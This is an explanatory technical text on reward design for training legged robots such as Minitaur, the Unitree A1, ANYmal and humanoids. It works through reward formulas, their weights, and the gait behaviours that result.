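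The robot could measure most of this itself. An inertial sensor, which measures rotation and tilt, provided the roll angle, and sensors in the motors provided the leg angles. The software estimated the joint acceleration from the last three commands, so that term needed no sensor. But Minitaur could not measure how far it had walked. A motion capture system in the laboratory tracked its position, and a separate computer job calculated the rewards from those positions. The policy never received the position, so the robot could later walk without the tracking system, but it could not have continued this training outdoors.

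An attempt lasted at most 10 seconds and ended early if the robot fell. A person then had to set it upright, and also had to turn it around or carry it back when it ran out of space. Training took about 400 attempts and two hours. The 160,000 control steps amount to about 53 minutes of movement at 50 steps a second, so the robot was idle for more than half of the two hours. Haarnoja and colleagues say the two most important problems left to solve are the dependence on manual resets and the lack of a safety system, which they would need before training larger robots.

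Minitaur learned to walk at 0.32 metres per second, or about 0.8 body lengths per second. It swung its front legs once per cycle while its rear legs pushed against the ground several times. Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot trotted at a similar speed and rhythm, but its joints moved quite differently. With the learned gait, its stance was wider and its body lower. The reward had no term for symmetry, rhythm or the order of the footsteps, so it did not specify which of these gaits the robot should learn.

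The researchers had trained the robot only on flat ground, but it also managed a slope, a pile of wooden blocks and a few steps down in all ten repetitions of each test. They attribute this to the variation in its actions during training. In a simulated version of the task, the same variation helped the algorithm get past a local optimum they call "diving forward", similar to the lunge in the room example.

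### A walk in the park: twenty minutes anywhere

Smith and colleagues wanted to train a robot outdoors, where there is no motion capture. They used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, and a laptop that updated the policy between one command and the next, 20 times a second. The reward had only two terms:

r = r_v − 0.1 × ω²

Here ω is the robot's turning rate, and r_v depends on its forward speed v and a target speed v_t. Any speed from v_t to 2v_t scores 1. Below v_t, the score is 1 − |v − v_t| / (2v_t), which reaches 0 when the robot walks backward at the target speed. The score also drops above 2v_t, and is 0 at 4v_t and above.

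With a target of 0.5 metres per second, a robot scores 0.5 per step for standing still, 0.75 for walking at 0.25 metres per second, and the maximum of 1 for walking at the target speed. Even a slight forward speed scores higher than standing still, so the reward favours walking.

In early tests, the A1 learned to dive onto its head. The software measured forward speed along the robot's own body, so once the robot pitched nose-down, falling counted as moving forward. A robot tilted 60 degrees downward and dropping straight down at 1 metre per second would register a forward speed of 0.87 metres per second. Smith and colleagues fixed this without changing what the reward was meant to encourage, by counting only the part of the speed parallel to the ground.

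In the first indoor experiments, a virtual-reality tracking system measured the robot's speed. Outdoors, the robot had to estimate it. One estimate came from adding up the accelerations recorded by its inertial sensor. Another came from the movement of its legs, because a planted foot moves backward relative to the body as fast as the body moves forward. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, merged the two. The result was much less accurate than the tracking system's measurement and consistently too low.

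The robot learned to walk anyway. A speed estimate that is always too low mostly raises the speed the robot must reach to earn the maximum reward. If the estimate is 20 per cent too low, a robot with a target of 0.5 metres per second has to walk at 0.625 to score 1. Up to that point, faster walking still scores higher than slower walking, so the updates still push the policy toward faster walking. The wide range of speeds that score 1 also makes the reward less sensitive to errors.

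An attempt ended only when the robot tilted more than 30 degrees sideways, forward or backward. A second policy, taken from earlier work, then stood it up again. When someone lifted the robot to keep it inside the training area, training continued with a reward of 0. The software detected lifting by the absence of contact at all four feet, so a gait would also lose its reward whenever all the feet were in the air.

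In four runs on flat foam tiles, the robot learned to walk every time within 20,000 time steps, which is about 17 minutes of data and 20 minutes overall. At first it mostly shuffled backward. After 5 minutes it could inch forward, and after 10 it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes, it walked more cautiously and kept its balance. It also learned to walk on a memory foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark. On the bark, it learned to kick its front feet up to dig itself out.

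The reward was simple partly because Smith and colleagues had restricted what the robot could do. Each joint could move only 0.2 or 0.4 radians either side of a default pose. Without this limit, the robot made no progress in simulation under the same reward. The limit helps much as Genghis's ready-made leg swings did, by removing most of the bad options before learning begins. Simulation still provides far more experience, since thousands of simulated ANYmal robots can together collect about 80 hours of it in the same 20 minutes.

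### When the robot misjudges its own speed

Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, describe the speed estimate as the most important of the robot's measurements and the hardest to get right. They trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot called HoneyBadger. An estimate made only by adding up accelerations was good at first but drifted from the true speed within a few seconds. Including leg movements in the calculation stopped most of the drift but made the estimate too low. HoneyBadger has no contact sensors in its feet, so the software assumes that all four are always on the ground. It therefore counts a foot swinging forward as the body moving backward, which lowers the average.

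Their reward used the same speed score as the A1's and added penalties for tilting and for motor torque:

r = max(r_v − 0.1 × ω² − 10 × θ² − 0.0003 × τ², 0)

Here θ is the tilt of the body and τ the motor torque. All of these are available on board. A tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, subtracts 0.1 points. As in ANYmal's training, a negative total counts as zero. In simulation, adding the penalties to the speed score halved the number of falls without reducing speed. This saves a lot of work when a person has to pick the robot up after each fall.

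HoneyBadger reached up to 0.85 metres per second indoors after 8 minutes of raw training, or 25 minutes including resets and other interruptions. It fell 15 times in that period. When the researchers asked it to walk in random directions outdoors, it ended up standing still. In simulation, it had helped to start with easy directions and add harder ones as the robot's speed errors shrank, but the physical robot's speed estimate was too noisy for the researchers to judge when to add them. A version of the controller with a built-in trot, which the policy only had to adjust, did learn to walk forward and sideways, although not at full speed.

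A tracking camera can also measure speed without a laboratory. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) introduces a method for adjusting the weights of reward terms during training and reports a test on a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. The software estimated both the reward and the penalties from a camera at the front of the robot. After 300 episodes, which took almost an hour, the robot completed five trials without falling.

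### STRIDE: rewarding acceleration

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) instead base the reward on acceleration, which an inertial sensor measures directly. They designed it for humanoids, which fall more easily than four-legged robots and need more experience to learn.

The engineer still commands a speed, such as 0.5 metres per second. The software turns this into a reference speed that rises from zero by at most 0.75 metres per second each second, so it reaches 0.5 after two-thirds of a second. The software also keeps a running estimate of the robot's speed by adding up its accelerations. It calculates a goal acceleration g from the gap between the reference speed and the estimated speed. If the robot is too slow, g is positive and grows for as long as the robot stays too slow.

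A walking body speeds up and slows down within every step, so the software smooths both the goal and the measured acceleration a over roughly a quarter of a second. The first part of the reward compares them:

r_acc = a(2g − a) / 0.75²

This term is highest when a equals g. With a goal of 0.6, a robot that accelerates at 0.6 scores 0.64, one that accelerates at 0.3 scores 0.48, and one that accelerates backward at 0.3 scores −0.8. A robot that stands still scores 0, so it has to start moving to earn any reward from this term.

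Once the robot walks steadily, however, its acceleration is zero, and this term gives it nothing either. A second term therefore rewards it for holding its speed:

r_hold = exp(−(v̂ − v_ref)² / (0.25 × v_cmd²))

Here v̂ is the estimated speed, v_ref the reference speed and v_cmd the commanded speed. When the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second and the reference speed has reached it, a robot walking at 0.5 scores 1, one walking at 0.4 scores 0.85, and one standing still scores 0.02. Under the A1's reward, standing still scored half the maximum.

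The full reward is a weighted sum multiplied by the time step, 0.02 seconds. The acceleration term has a weight of 10, the hold term has a weight of 5, and smaller terms cover posture and smooth movement. A fall subtracts 2 points. The hold term adds 5 points for each second of perfect steady walking, so a robot that falls loses far more from the walking it misses than from the penalty.

Bohlinger and Peters tested this only in simulation, on models of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. They trained one simulated robot at a time to imitate learning on a physical one. In all four runs, two for each model, the robot learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of experience. With the finished policies, the simulated robots walked at 0.48 metres per second and completed every episode.

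The reward was only part of the reason. The researchers also made the joints stiffer, so that they followed commands more closely, and trained the policy on mirror images of its experience, since the mirror image of a good step with the left leg is a good step with the right. With softer joints, the T1 needed 66 minutes instead of 13. With softer joints and no mirroring, only half the runs produced a walking policy within the 83 minutes available.

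Two obstacles remain before this works on a physical humanoid. The first is that the simulated sensor had no errors. A real one might read 0.05 metres per second squared too high, which would make the estimated speed 0.6 metres per second too high by the end of a 12-second episode. A stationary robot would then appear to be walking faster than commanded. Bohlinger and Peters expect such accumulating errors to affect the hold term, because it still depends on an estimate of speed even though it needs no separate measurement of it.

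The other obstacle is falling. The robot fell about 440 times in each run, compared with more than 2,000 times without stiff joints and mirroring. Nearly all of the 440 falls came before it could walk, about one every two seconds during the first 13 minutes of experience. If someone needed one minute to set the robot upright each time, the resets would take more than seven hours.

### SHOES: dropping the shaping terms

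A robot that has already learned to walk in simulation can avoid most of those falls. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) started with a policy trained in simulation and used training on the physical robot only to correct it. They fitted a four-legged Unitree Go2 with human shoes, which changed its weight, grip and foot shape. Under the original policy, the robot then walked noticeably worse, especially backward.

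In simulation, 4,096 copies of the robot without shoes had learned to walk with 15 reward terms. Two terms reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The other 13 concern how it walks, including its posture, the smoothness of its commands, the timing and height of its footsteps, slipping feet and hard landings. A simulator can supply the exact values these terms need, but some, such as the height of each foot or the angular momentum of the whole robot, are hard to measure on a physical machine.

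For training on the robot, Tsuruhara and colleagues set the weights of all 13 terms to zero because of what the robot learned, not because of its sensors. The original policy already had the habits it had learned from these terms, and when the researchers kept the terms, the robot ended up standing still or walking overcautiously. They report this as an observation, without figures.

The formulas suggest why it happened. Most of the penalties fall to almost nothing when the robot stands still, while the original speed term pays nearly as much for standing as for walking at low commanded speeds. The researchers also made this term much stricter and raised its weight from 1 to 10. This is what each version pays per step when the command is 0.3 metres per second, assuming that the robot moves in the right direction and does not bounce:

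| Actual speed (m/s) | Original speed term (maximum 1) | Speed term on the robot (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 10 |

Under the original term, a robot that stands still gives up only 0.30 points per step and can easily save that much in penalties, while under the new term it gives up almost all of the reward. A robot that can't yet walk would struggle to learn from the stricter term, because standing still and creeping forward both score practically nothing, but one that already walks gets a clear signal from it.

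The two remaining terms are also easy to measure. A tracking camera on the robot measures its speed, and the inertial sensor measures its turning rate.

To preserve the habits learned in simulation, the researchers froze the original network, which had roughly 190,000 parameters, and trained only about 5,600 new ones around it. The new parameters had no effect at first, so the robot began by walking exactly as before. The researchers also limited how much the new parameters could change the network's internal signals. In a single test without that limit, the policy learned only to avoid falling and walked no better than the unadapted one. The reward no longer had any terms for good posture or smooth movement, so the frozen network and the limit had to preserve them.

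In simulation, shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67.0 per cent of its barefoot speed, averaged over 24 combinations of speed and direction. After 30,000 steps of adaptation, or 10 minutes of walking, the speed recovered to 93.5 per cent. With four more unusual kinds of footwear, including skates and Japanese geta sandals, the share of attempts that ended in a fall dropped from 55.4 to 6.3 per cent, although the reward no longer penalised falling. The commands became somewhat jerkier, and the measure of this that the original reward had penalised rose from 0.725 to 0.790.

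On the physical Go2, the researchers measured the speed for one command, walking backward at 0.30 metres per second. With shoes, the robot reached 0.10 metres per second before the training and 0.25 after it. The original policy reached only 0.15 without shoes, so the training had also corrected some of the mismatch between the simulator and the real robot.

To keep the robot from wandering off during training, the software picked random points inside a 3-by-2-metre box and commanded the robot to walk towards them. No emergency intervention was needed. But SHOES has no automatic way to recover from a fall, so if the footwear made the robot fall often, someone would have to set it back on its feet each time before training could continue.

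## ANYmal: nine reward terms for walking on command

The Go2 that adapted to wearing shoes started with a policy from a simulator, where 4,096 copies of the robot learned to walk at once. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues showed how fast this kind of training could be. They used ANYmal C, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, and commanded each simulated copy to walk at a random speed in a random direction. Their reward had nine terms. They also released their training code, legged_gym. Reward functions from 2026 still contain most of those nine terms, often with very different weights.

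### The nine terms

At every time step, the training software multiplies each term by its weight and by the length of the step, 0.02 seconds, then adds the results. The weights are therefore in points per second. A robot that follows its speed command perfectly earns 1 point per second from the first term.

| Term | Formula | Weight | What the robot could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−‖v*ₓᵧ − vₓᵧ‖² / 0.25) | 1 | Stand still |
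| Turn tracking | exp(−(ω*_z − ω_z)² / 0.25) | 0.5 | Walk in circles |
| Vertical speed | −v_z² | 4 | Bounce |
| Roll and pitch rate | −‖ωₓᵧ‖² | 0.05 | Rock sideways or back and forth |
| Joint motion | −‖q̈‖² − ‖q̇‖² | 0.001 | Jerk its legs |
| Joint torque | −‖τ‖² | 0.00002 | Strain its motors |
| Action rate | −‖q̇*‖² | 0.25 | Change its commands faster than the motors can follow |
| Collisions | −n | 0.001 | Walk on its knees |
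| Air time | Σ (t_air − 0.5) | 2 | Take short, rapid steps |

Here v is the velocity of the body, ω its rate of rotation, q the joint angles and τ the joint torques. One dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. An asterisk marks a commanded value, which for the joints is the target angle from the policy. Double bars with a small 2 mean the sum of the squares. The number of collisions, n, includes any contact at the knees or shanks, as well as feet hitting a vertical surface.

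Rudin and colleagues do not report training runs with single terms removed, so the last column lists behavior that the formulas would allow. The robot could walk in circles because the software measures speed relative to the robot's own body. A robot that walks forward while steadily turning can match a forward speed command exactly.

The air-time term is the least obvious. Rudin and colleagues added it to encourage longer steps, which they found more visually appealing. t_air is the number of seconds a foot spent off the ground, and in practice the software applies the term only when that foot lands. A swing of 0.7 seconds adds 0.008 points, and a swing of 0.3 seconds subtracts 0.008. A robot that never lifts its feet loses no points from this term, because no foot ever lands.

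None of the nine terms penalises a fall, so a robot that falls loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards. A perfect walker earns 0.03 points per step from the two tracking terms. With the discount factor of 0.99, its expected return from them is 3 points, so it would lose roughly that much by falling.

### How much a speed error costs

The tracking terms use an exponential function that equals 1 when the robot follows the command exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Subtracting the squared error would be simpler.

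| Speed error (m/s) | Exponential reward | Squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.0000001 | −4.00 |

For small errors, the exponential reward is close to 1 minus four times the squared error, so it works like a squared-error penalty plus an alive bonus of 1 point per second. The bonus removes the incentive to fall that a pure penalty creates, but a robot can collect much of it without moving, which was the other problem in the room example.

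A robot commanded to walk at 0.25 metres per second earns 78 per cent of the speed term by standing still. If the command includes no turning, the robot also earns the full 0.5 points per second for turn tracking, for a total of 1.28 out of 1.5. Walking can add at most 0.22 points per second, so it scores higher than standing still only if the penalties for moving total less than that.

Standing still earns much less reward when the commands are faster. If the commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1 metre per second, both forward and sideways, a robot that never moves earns only about 19 per cent of the speed term on average. But the policy can still learn to stand still when the command is slow and walk when it is fast, because the command is one of its inputs.

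The exponential reward also has a weakness at high speeds. Suppose the command is 2 metres per second and the robot goes from standing still to walking at 0.5. The squared-error penalty falls from 4 to 2.25, but the exponential reward rises only from almost nothing to 0.0001, which is hardly distinguishable from noise. The exponential reward changes fastest at an error of about 0.35 metres per second, so it is most useful when the robot is already fairly close to its target speed. Training with a mix of speeds helps, because the policy can learn to walk at slow commands first and use the same parameters at faster ones.

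### The printed weights and the ones in use

The weights printed in the 2021 paper probably won't produce a walking robot. Suppose the eight thigh and calf joints each swing 0.3 radians either side of a middle position, twice a second. Each joint's squared acceleration then averages about 1,120, so at the printed weight of 0.001, the joint-motion penalty is about 9 points per second. The two tracking terms together can earn at most 1.5 points per second. The collision weight, by contrast, seems too small. A robot that walked on two knees for a full 20-second episode would lose 0.04 points, while perfect tracking over the same episode would earn 30.

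The released code seems to have used different values. Context7's *legged gym*, an automatically generated guide to the code, includes an example configuration for a user's own robot. The example gives collisions a weight of 1 instead of 0.001, vertical speed 2 instead of 4, and air time 1 instead of 2. This does not prove what the researchers used for ANYmal, but later ANYmal settings also suggest that the code's values differed.

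The legged_gym team moved all its training environments to Isaac Lab, a newer framework, in January 2024, according to a copy of the project's notice on Ecosyste.ms. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list the Isaac Lab reward weights for two versions of ANYmal in *Bridging the Gap*. They were testing whether soft actor-critic, the algorithm used on Minitaur, could match PPO in large simulations, and deliberately left the rewards unchanged.

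| Term | 2021 paper | Isaac Lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1 | 1 |
| Turn tracking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | 4 | 2 |
| Roll and pitch rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | 0.001 | 0.00000025 |
| Joint torque | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Action rate | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Collisions | 0.001 | 1 |
| Air time | 2 | 0.125 |

The joint-motion weight is 4,000 times smaller in Isaac Lab, and the term now covers only acceleration, not speed. In the example above, the penalty drops from 9 points per second to about 0.002. The collision weight is 1,000 times larger, so the penalty for a knee on the ground is as large as the reward for perfect speed tracking. The action-rate weights are not directly comparable because the 2021 formula uses the change in the target angles per second, while the newer one uses the change in the policy's outputs from one step to the next.

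Reward weights also depend on the robot. Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalty when they trained the Unitree A1, which weighs about a quarter as much as ANYmal. But in Isaac Lab, the torque weight for the A1 is 20 times ANYmal's. The larger weight makes sense if the engineers wanted the penalty to matter equally for both robots. If a lighter robot needs a quarter of the torque, its squared torque is only a sixteenth as large, so a similar penalty needs a weight about 16 times as large.

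### Twenty minutes of training

Rudin and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics processor. For each update, every robot took 24 steps, which gave PPO 98,304 steps to learn from. After 1,500 updates, each robot had 12 minutes of simulated experience, or about 820 hours across all of them. The whole run took less than 20 minutes, and training on flat ground alone took less than four.

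The robots trained on flat ground, slopes, rough ground, stairs and scattered obstacles, and each began on an easy version. The software laid out the terrain in squares with 8-metre sides and put each robot in the middle of one. A robot that walked past the edge moved to a harder square in its next episode, while one that covered less than half the distance its command required moved to an easier square. As the levels got harder, the steps and obstacles grew from 5 to 20 centimetres and the slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. Robots that completed the hardest level moved to a random one, so that the policy would keep training on what it had already learned.

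After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs. Climbing stairs and crossing obstacles took longer to learn, but after 1,000 updates robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain. To prepare the policy for a real robot, the researchers also varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed each robot every 10 seconds.

This progression affects what a robot can learn without changing the reward formula. A robot that stands still stays on easy ground, where its first attempts at walking are more likely to succeed, but failing to advance does not lower its reward.

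#### One reward for every terrain

The reward was the same everywhere, so on stairs the penalty on vertical speed conflicts with the reward for tracking the commanded speed. If the steps are 0.2 metres high and 0.3 metres deep, a robot moving forward at 0.75 metres per second has to rise at 0.5 metres per second. With the printed weight of 4, the penalty is then 1 point per second, which cancels everything the robot earns from perfect speed tracking, while standing still would earn 0.11 points per second.

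Slower climbing scores better than either. At 0.45 metres per second, the robot earns 0.70 for speed tracking and loses 0.36 for rising, which leaves 0.34. With Isaac Lab's weight of 2, the highest-scoring speed is about 0.6 metres per second. The formula rewards the robot for climbing more slowly than commanded, even though it contains no rule about stairs.

When Rudin and colleagues tested the trained policy in simulation with a forward command of 0.75 metres per second, the robot climbed steps of up to 0.2 metres nearly every time. But they counted a crossing as a success whenever the body touched nothing, regardless of the robot's speed. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by reducing the weight of the vertical-speed penalty to zero once the Unitree Go2 robot can walk steadily.

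#### Why time-outs matter more with thousands of robots

A full episode lasts 1,000 steps, but each update uses only 24 from each robot. An episode can therefore continue through more than 40 updates, and time-outs can happen in the middle of a batch. Rudin and colleagues concluded that many earlier programs relied on the assumption that episodes either never time out or do so only on the last step of a batch.

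If the software treated these time-outs as falls, the critic's predicted return for a perfect walker would drop from 3 points to about 2.7. Adding the critic's prediction of the missing rewards prevents this.

Soft actor-critic needs a different version of this correction because it reuses old steps, and a prediction made when the robot collected the data becomes outdated as the critic improves. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the robot's situation just before each reset and recalculate the missing rewards each time the algorithm uses that step. This was one of several changes that let soft actor-critic match PPO on all the robots they tested, although it needed more computing time.

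### What the reward left open

ANYmal always learned to trot, swinging diagonal pairs of legs together, although none of the reward terms specified a gait. The penalties probably helped, because a trot keeps the body from bouncing, pitching or rolling much. Hopping with all four feet together moves the body up and down, using the front and rear legs as pairs makes it pitch, and using the left and right legs as pairs makes it roll.

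The details were much less reliable. Rudin and colleagues report that the robot often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. Both problems fit gaps in the formula. None of the nine terms includes body height, and the vertical-speed term penalizes only changes in height, so it doesn't penalize a robot for walking in a permanent crouch. The air-time term doesn't penalize a dragged foot because the foot never lands. The reward also has no term for symmetry, so the robot can walk on three legs if it still follows its command.

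The researchers fixed these faults by adjusting the weights until a policy met their requirements. They don't say which weights they changed or how many attempts it took. Fast training made such attempts practical. They list earlier methods for rough terrain that took 12 to 120 hours to train. With 20-minute runs, an engineer can try about 24 sets of weights in an eight-hour day.

The resulting policy worked on the physical ANYmal, including on stairs. The robot mapped the ground with a laser scanner. Although the policy had trained in simulation with random errors of up to 0.1 metres in each measurement of the ground's height, errors in the real map still made it less reliable than in simulation, mainly at high speeds. The researchers therefore limited the robot's speed commands to 0.6 metres per second.

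#### A two-legged robot needs another term

The same reward and training settings also worked for an older ANYmal and for an ANYmal C with an arm that added about 20 per cent to its weight. Cassie, a two-legged robot, did not learn to walk with them, so Rudin and colleagues added a reward for standing on one foot. Cassie then learned to cross the same terrains.

The nine terms do not require a robot to use its feet one at a time. A two-legged robot could hop with both feet together or shuffle with both on the ground. Rewarding it for having exactly one foot on the ground discourages hopping and shuffling, and the speed term discourages it from just balancing on one leg.

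Later rewards for two-legged robots deal with this in other ways. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) subtracts points whenever both feet of a left-right pair are in the air. This discourages hopping but not shuffling, so it uses other terms to discourage shuffling. The Isaac Lab rewards for humanoids use a separate two-legged version of the air-time term and add a penalty of 200 for falling. If the software multiplies this penalty by the time step, as in the 2021 reward, a fall subtracts 4 points, which is as much as a Unitree H1 humanoid can earn from its tracking terms by walking perfectly.

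### Keeping penalties from stopping the robot

A robot that has just begun to walk is clumsy, so it loses far more points to penalties than it will later. Suppose it matches a commanded speed of 0.25 metres per second exactly, but loses 1 point per second for moving clumsily. Walking then scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points per second, while standing still scores 1.28. With practice it might lose only 0.1 points per second, which would raise the score for walking to 1.4. But it may never practise enough to reach that score.

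One solution is to phase in the penalties by multiplying them by a coefficient c that rises from 0 to 1. Clumsy walking then scores 1.5 − c, which is higher than standing still as long as c is below 0.22. If the robot starts walking more smoothly before c reaches that point, walking scores higher than standing still throughout.

Bohlinger and Peters use a coefficient of this kind to train policies for up to 50 different robots, including four-legged, six-legged and humanoid ones. It rises as the robots perform better, so conditions get harder only when the robots can cope. The same coefficient changes what counts as a failure. At first, an episode ends when the body drops below 80 per cent of its normal standing height. That limit falls towards zero during training, while a penalty for being at the wrong height grows. At full strength, this penalty is 0.3 points per second for a body 0.1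 metres too low. The penalty also addresses ANYmal's habit of walking in a crouch.

#### Clipping the total at zero

The other protection is clipping, which counts a negative total reward as zero. ANYmal's and HoneyBadger's training both used it. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on legged_gym, clips the total after adding up all the weighted terms, as its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows. Clipping is on by default in the framework's *legged robot config*.

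Suppose an untrained robot thrashes around, earning 0.6 points per second for tracking and losing 2 in penalties. Clipping raises its total from −1.4 to 0, so the robot gains nothing by falling early.

But clipping also discards information. If the robot halves its penalties from 2 to 1, its total rises from −1.4 to −0.4, but the clipped reward is still 0, so the update doesn't reflect the improvement. Clipping also limits how much reward the robot can lose for a single violent movement. If a kick lasts one time step and carries a penalty of 2 points, a robot that was walking perfectly loses only the 0.03 points it would have earned in that step. Raising a penalty to prevent rare, violent movements may therefore have no effect.

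A robot whose total stays at zero also has no reason to remain upright, because falling scores zero too. Bohlinger and Peters handle this by adding a small bonus after clipping:

r = max(tracking + c × (bonus − penalties), 0) + c × bonus

Each bonus is 0.05 points per second. The one inside the brackets can offset some penalties, but clipping may erase it. The one outside always counts, so a robot that stays up scores slightly more than one that falls, however badly it moves. The outside bonus adds at most 0.1 points of discounted return, compared with 6 points for perfect tracking with the weights used. That is enough to break the tie without making standing still much more attractive. The bonus grows with c, as do the penalties that make it necessary.

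Sabatini and colleagues give Isaac Lab's reward as a weighted sum without clipping. Its joint penalties are so small that ordinary walking should rarely make the total negative, although a robot that lands on its knees can still receive a negative total.

### The same terms in 2026

Six reward tables from 2026 show how engineers have changed the reward design. Besides those already mentioned, they include tables from *FT-WBC*, which trains a Go2 with an arm to keep working after a motor fails, and *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026), which trains a large Unitree B1 in simulation to output torques instead of target angles.

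| Reward | Robot | Terms | Missing from the original nine | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabatini and colleagues | ANYmal B and D | 9 | None | None |
| Sabatini and colleagues | Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 | 8 | Collisions | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Unitree Go2 | 14 | Air time | Body height, motor power, hip position, smoother commands |
| *FT-WBC* | Unitree Go2 with an arm | 17 | Air time | Foot placement and height, slipping, posture, energy |
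| Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | Unitree B1 | 16 | Vertical speed | Alive bonus, gait, posture, slipping |
| Bohlinger and Peters | Up to 50 robots | 23 | None | Alive bonuses, body height, joint limits, slipping |

The count for *FT-WBC* covers only its first stage of training, before the arm starts to move. All six rewards keep the two tracking terms and the penalties for rolling and pitching, joint acceleration, torque and sudden changes in commands. In every reward except the B1's, speed tracking has twice the weight of turn tracking, as it did in 2021. Most of the added terms concern things the original formula didn't specify, such as body height, posture and what the feet do.

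The weights are hard to compare across papers because a weight is meaningful only together with its formula, and the formulas differ. Bohlinger and Peters average joint penalties over all the joints so that a robot with 30 joints does not lose more reward than one with 12. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use absolute values in places where the others use squares.

#### Different ways to reward a step

The air-time term has changed the most. In the online discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, one user reports that a four-legged robot barely lifted its feet without the term and did not learn to step with it, even after several changes to the threshold and weight. This is a single unconfirmed case, but it fits the formula, because a robot loses points when its foot lands after a short early step and loses none if it does not step.

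The B1 had the opposite problem: after long training, it swung its legs for too long at low speeds. Its air-time term had a threshold of 0.3 seconds and a weight of 5. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz think training probably favoured long swings because they earned more air-time reward, and kept the four legs' swing times equal because another term penalised differences between them.

Bohlinger and Peters changed the air-time term so that it can only subtract points. For a robot of standard size, a swing shorter than 0.4 seconds loses points and any longer swing scores 0, so the robot gains nothing by holding a foot in the air longer. Both Wu and colleagues and *FT-WBC* dropped air time and instead reward the robot for lifting its feet high enough. Foot height is more directly related to clearing an obstacle, but the engineer has to choose a suitable height.

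#### Stricter and looser speed tracking

Later papers still use the exponential function, but some print it differently. *FT-WBC* divides the squared error by 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz divide by 0.25 but don't square the error. Under either formula, a robot standing still at a command of 0.25 metres per second would earn 37 per cent of the speed term instead of 78 per cent. These differences may be misprints, so a reader who wants to repeat the training needs the code as well as the paper.

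Wu and colleagues loosen the tolerance on difficult ground, from 0.25 to as much as 0.5 on stairs and 0.75 on obstacles. Their printed formula multiplies the error by the tolerance, but they say a higher value makes tracking less strict, so they must have meant to divide. With a tolerance of 0.75, a speed error of 0.5 metres per second earns 0.72 instead of 0.37. This lets a robot slow down to cross an obstacle without losing most of its reward. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second also earns more, 0.26 instead of 0.02.

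They also changed the commands during training. When they trained with speeds of up to 1 metre per second from the start, the robot advanced quickly through the terrain but often leapt or moved its legs in rapid, jerky steps. Starting with commands of at most 0.5 metres per second and raising the limit in two stages led to steadier walking. The reward terms were the same in both cases, so the order of the commands affected how the robot walked.

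## Choosing a gait through the reward: the Unitree A1

ANYmal always learned to trot, although its reward had no term for a gait. Horses walk, trot and gallop as they speed up, and each gait uses the least energy over its own range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether an energy penalty would also make a robot change gait as it sped up. They trained the 12-kilogram Unitree A1 in simulation, without giving it an example or description of any gait.

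### Why standing still earns nothing

The reward at each step is:

r = 20 × v_t − 20 × |v − v_t| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 × Σ τᵢq̇ᵢ

The first term is an alive bonus that depends on the target speed v_t. The next three terms penalise errors in forward speed v, sideways speed v_y and turning rate ω. The last term adds up the mechanical power of all twelve motors, where the power of motor i is its torque τᵢ times the speed q̇ᵢ of its joint.

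A robot that stands still loses 20 × v_t for its speed error and gains 20 × v_t from the bonus, so the two cancel. Its mechanical power is also zero because its joints do not move. (The formula leaves out the current a real motor draws to hold up a load.) Standing therefore earns 0 at any target speed, which avoids the alive-bonus problem from the room example.

Below the target speed, the bonus and the speed penalty together leave 20v points. If the robot uses E joules per metre, its power is E × v, and a robot walking straight earns:

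r = 20v − 0.04Ev = (20 − 0.04E) × v

Walking earns more reward than standing still as long as it uses less than 500 joules per metre. Up to the target speed, every extra 0.1 metres per second adds 2 points before the energy penalty, however slow the robot is. ANYmal's exponential speed term adds almost nothing for the same increase when the robot is far below a fast target.

The training record fits this. After about 500 of the 15,000 updates, the simulated robot had learned to stand still and use very little energy. It then began to move forward and used slightly more.

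### Three speeds, three gaits

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights each time. They compared the policies' energy use with that of a model-predictive controller, which uses a model of the robot to plan the forces on the feet touching the ground. For this controller, an engineer sets the order of the footsteps and the path of each swinging foot in advance.

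| Target speed (m/s) | Gait learned | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, model-predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

In the walk, the feet moved one at a time: right front, left rear, left front, right rear. In the trot, diagonal pairs landed together. At the highest speed, the robot galloped for a few seconds, then switched to a bounce in which all four feet landed at about the same time. It spent roughly half of each bounce in the air.

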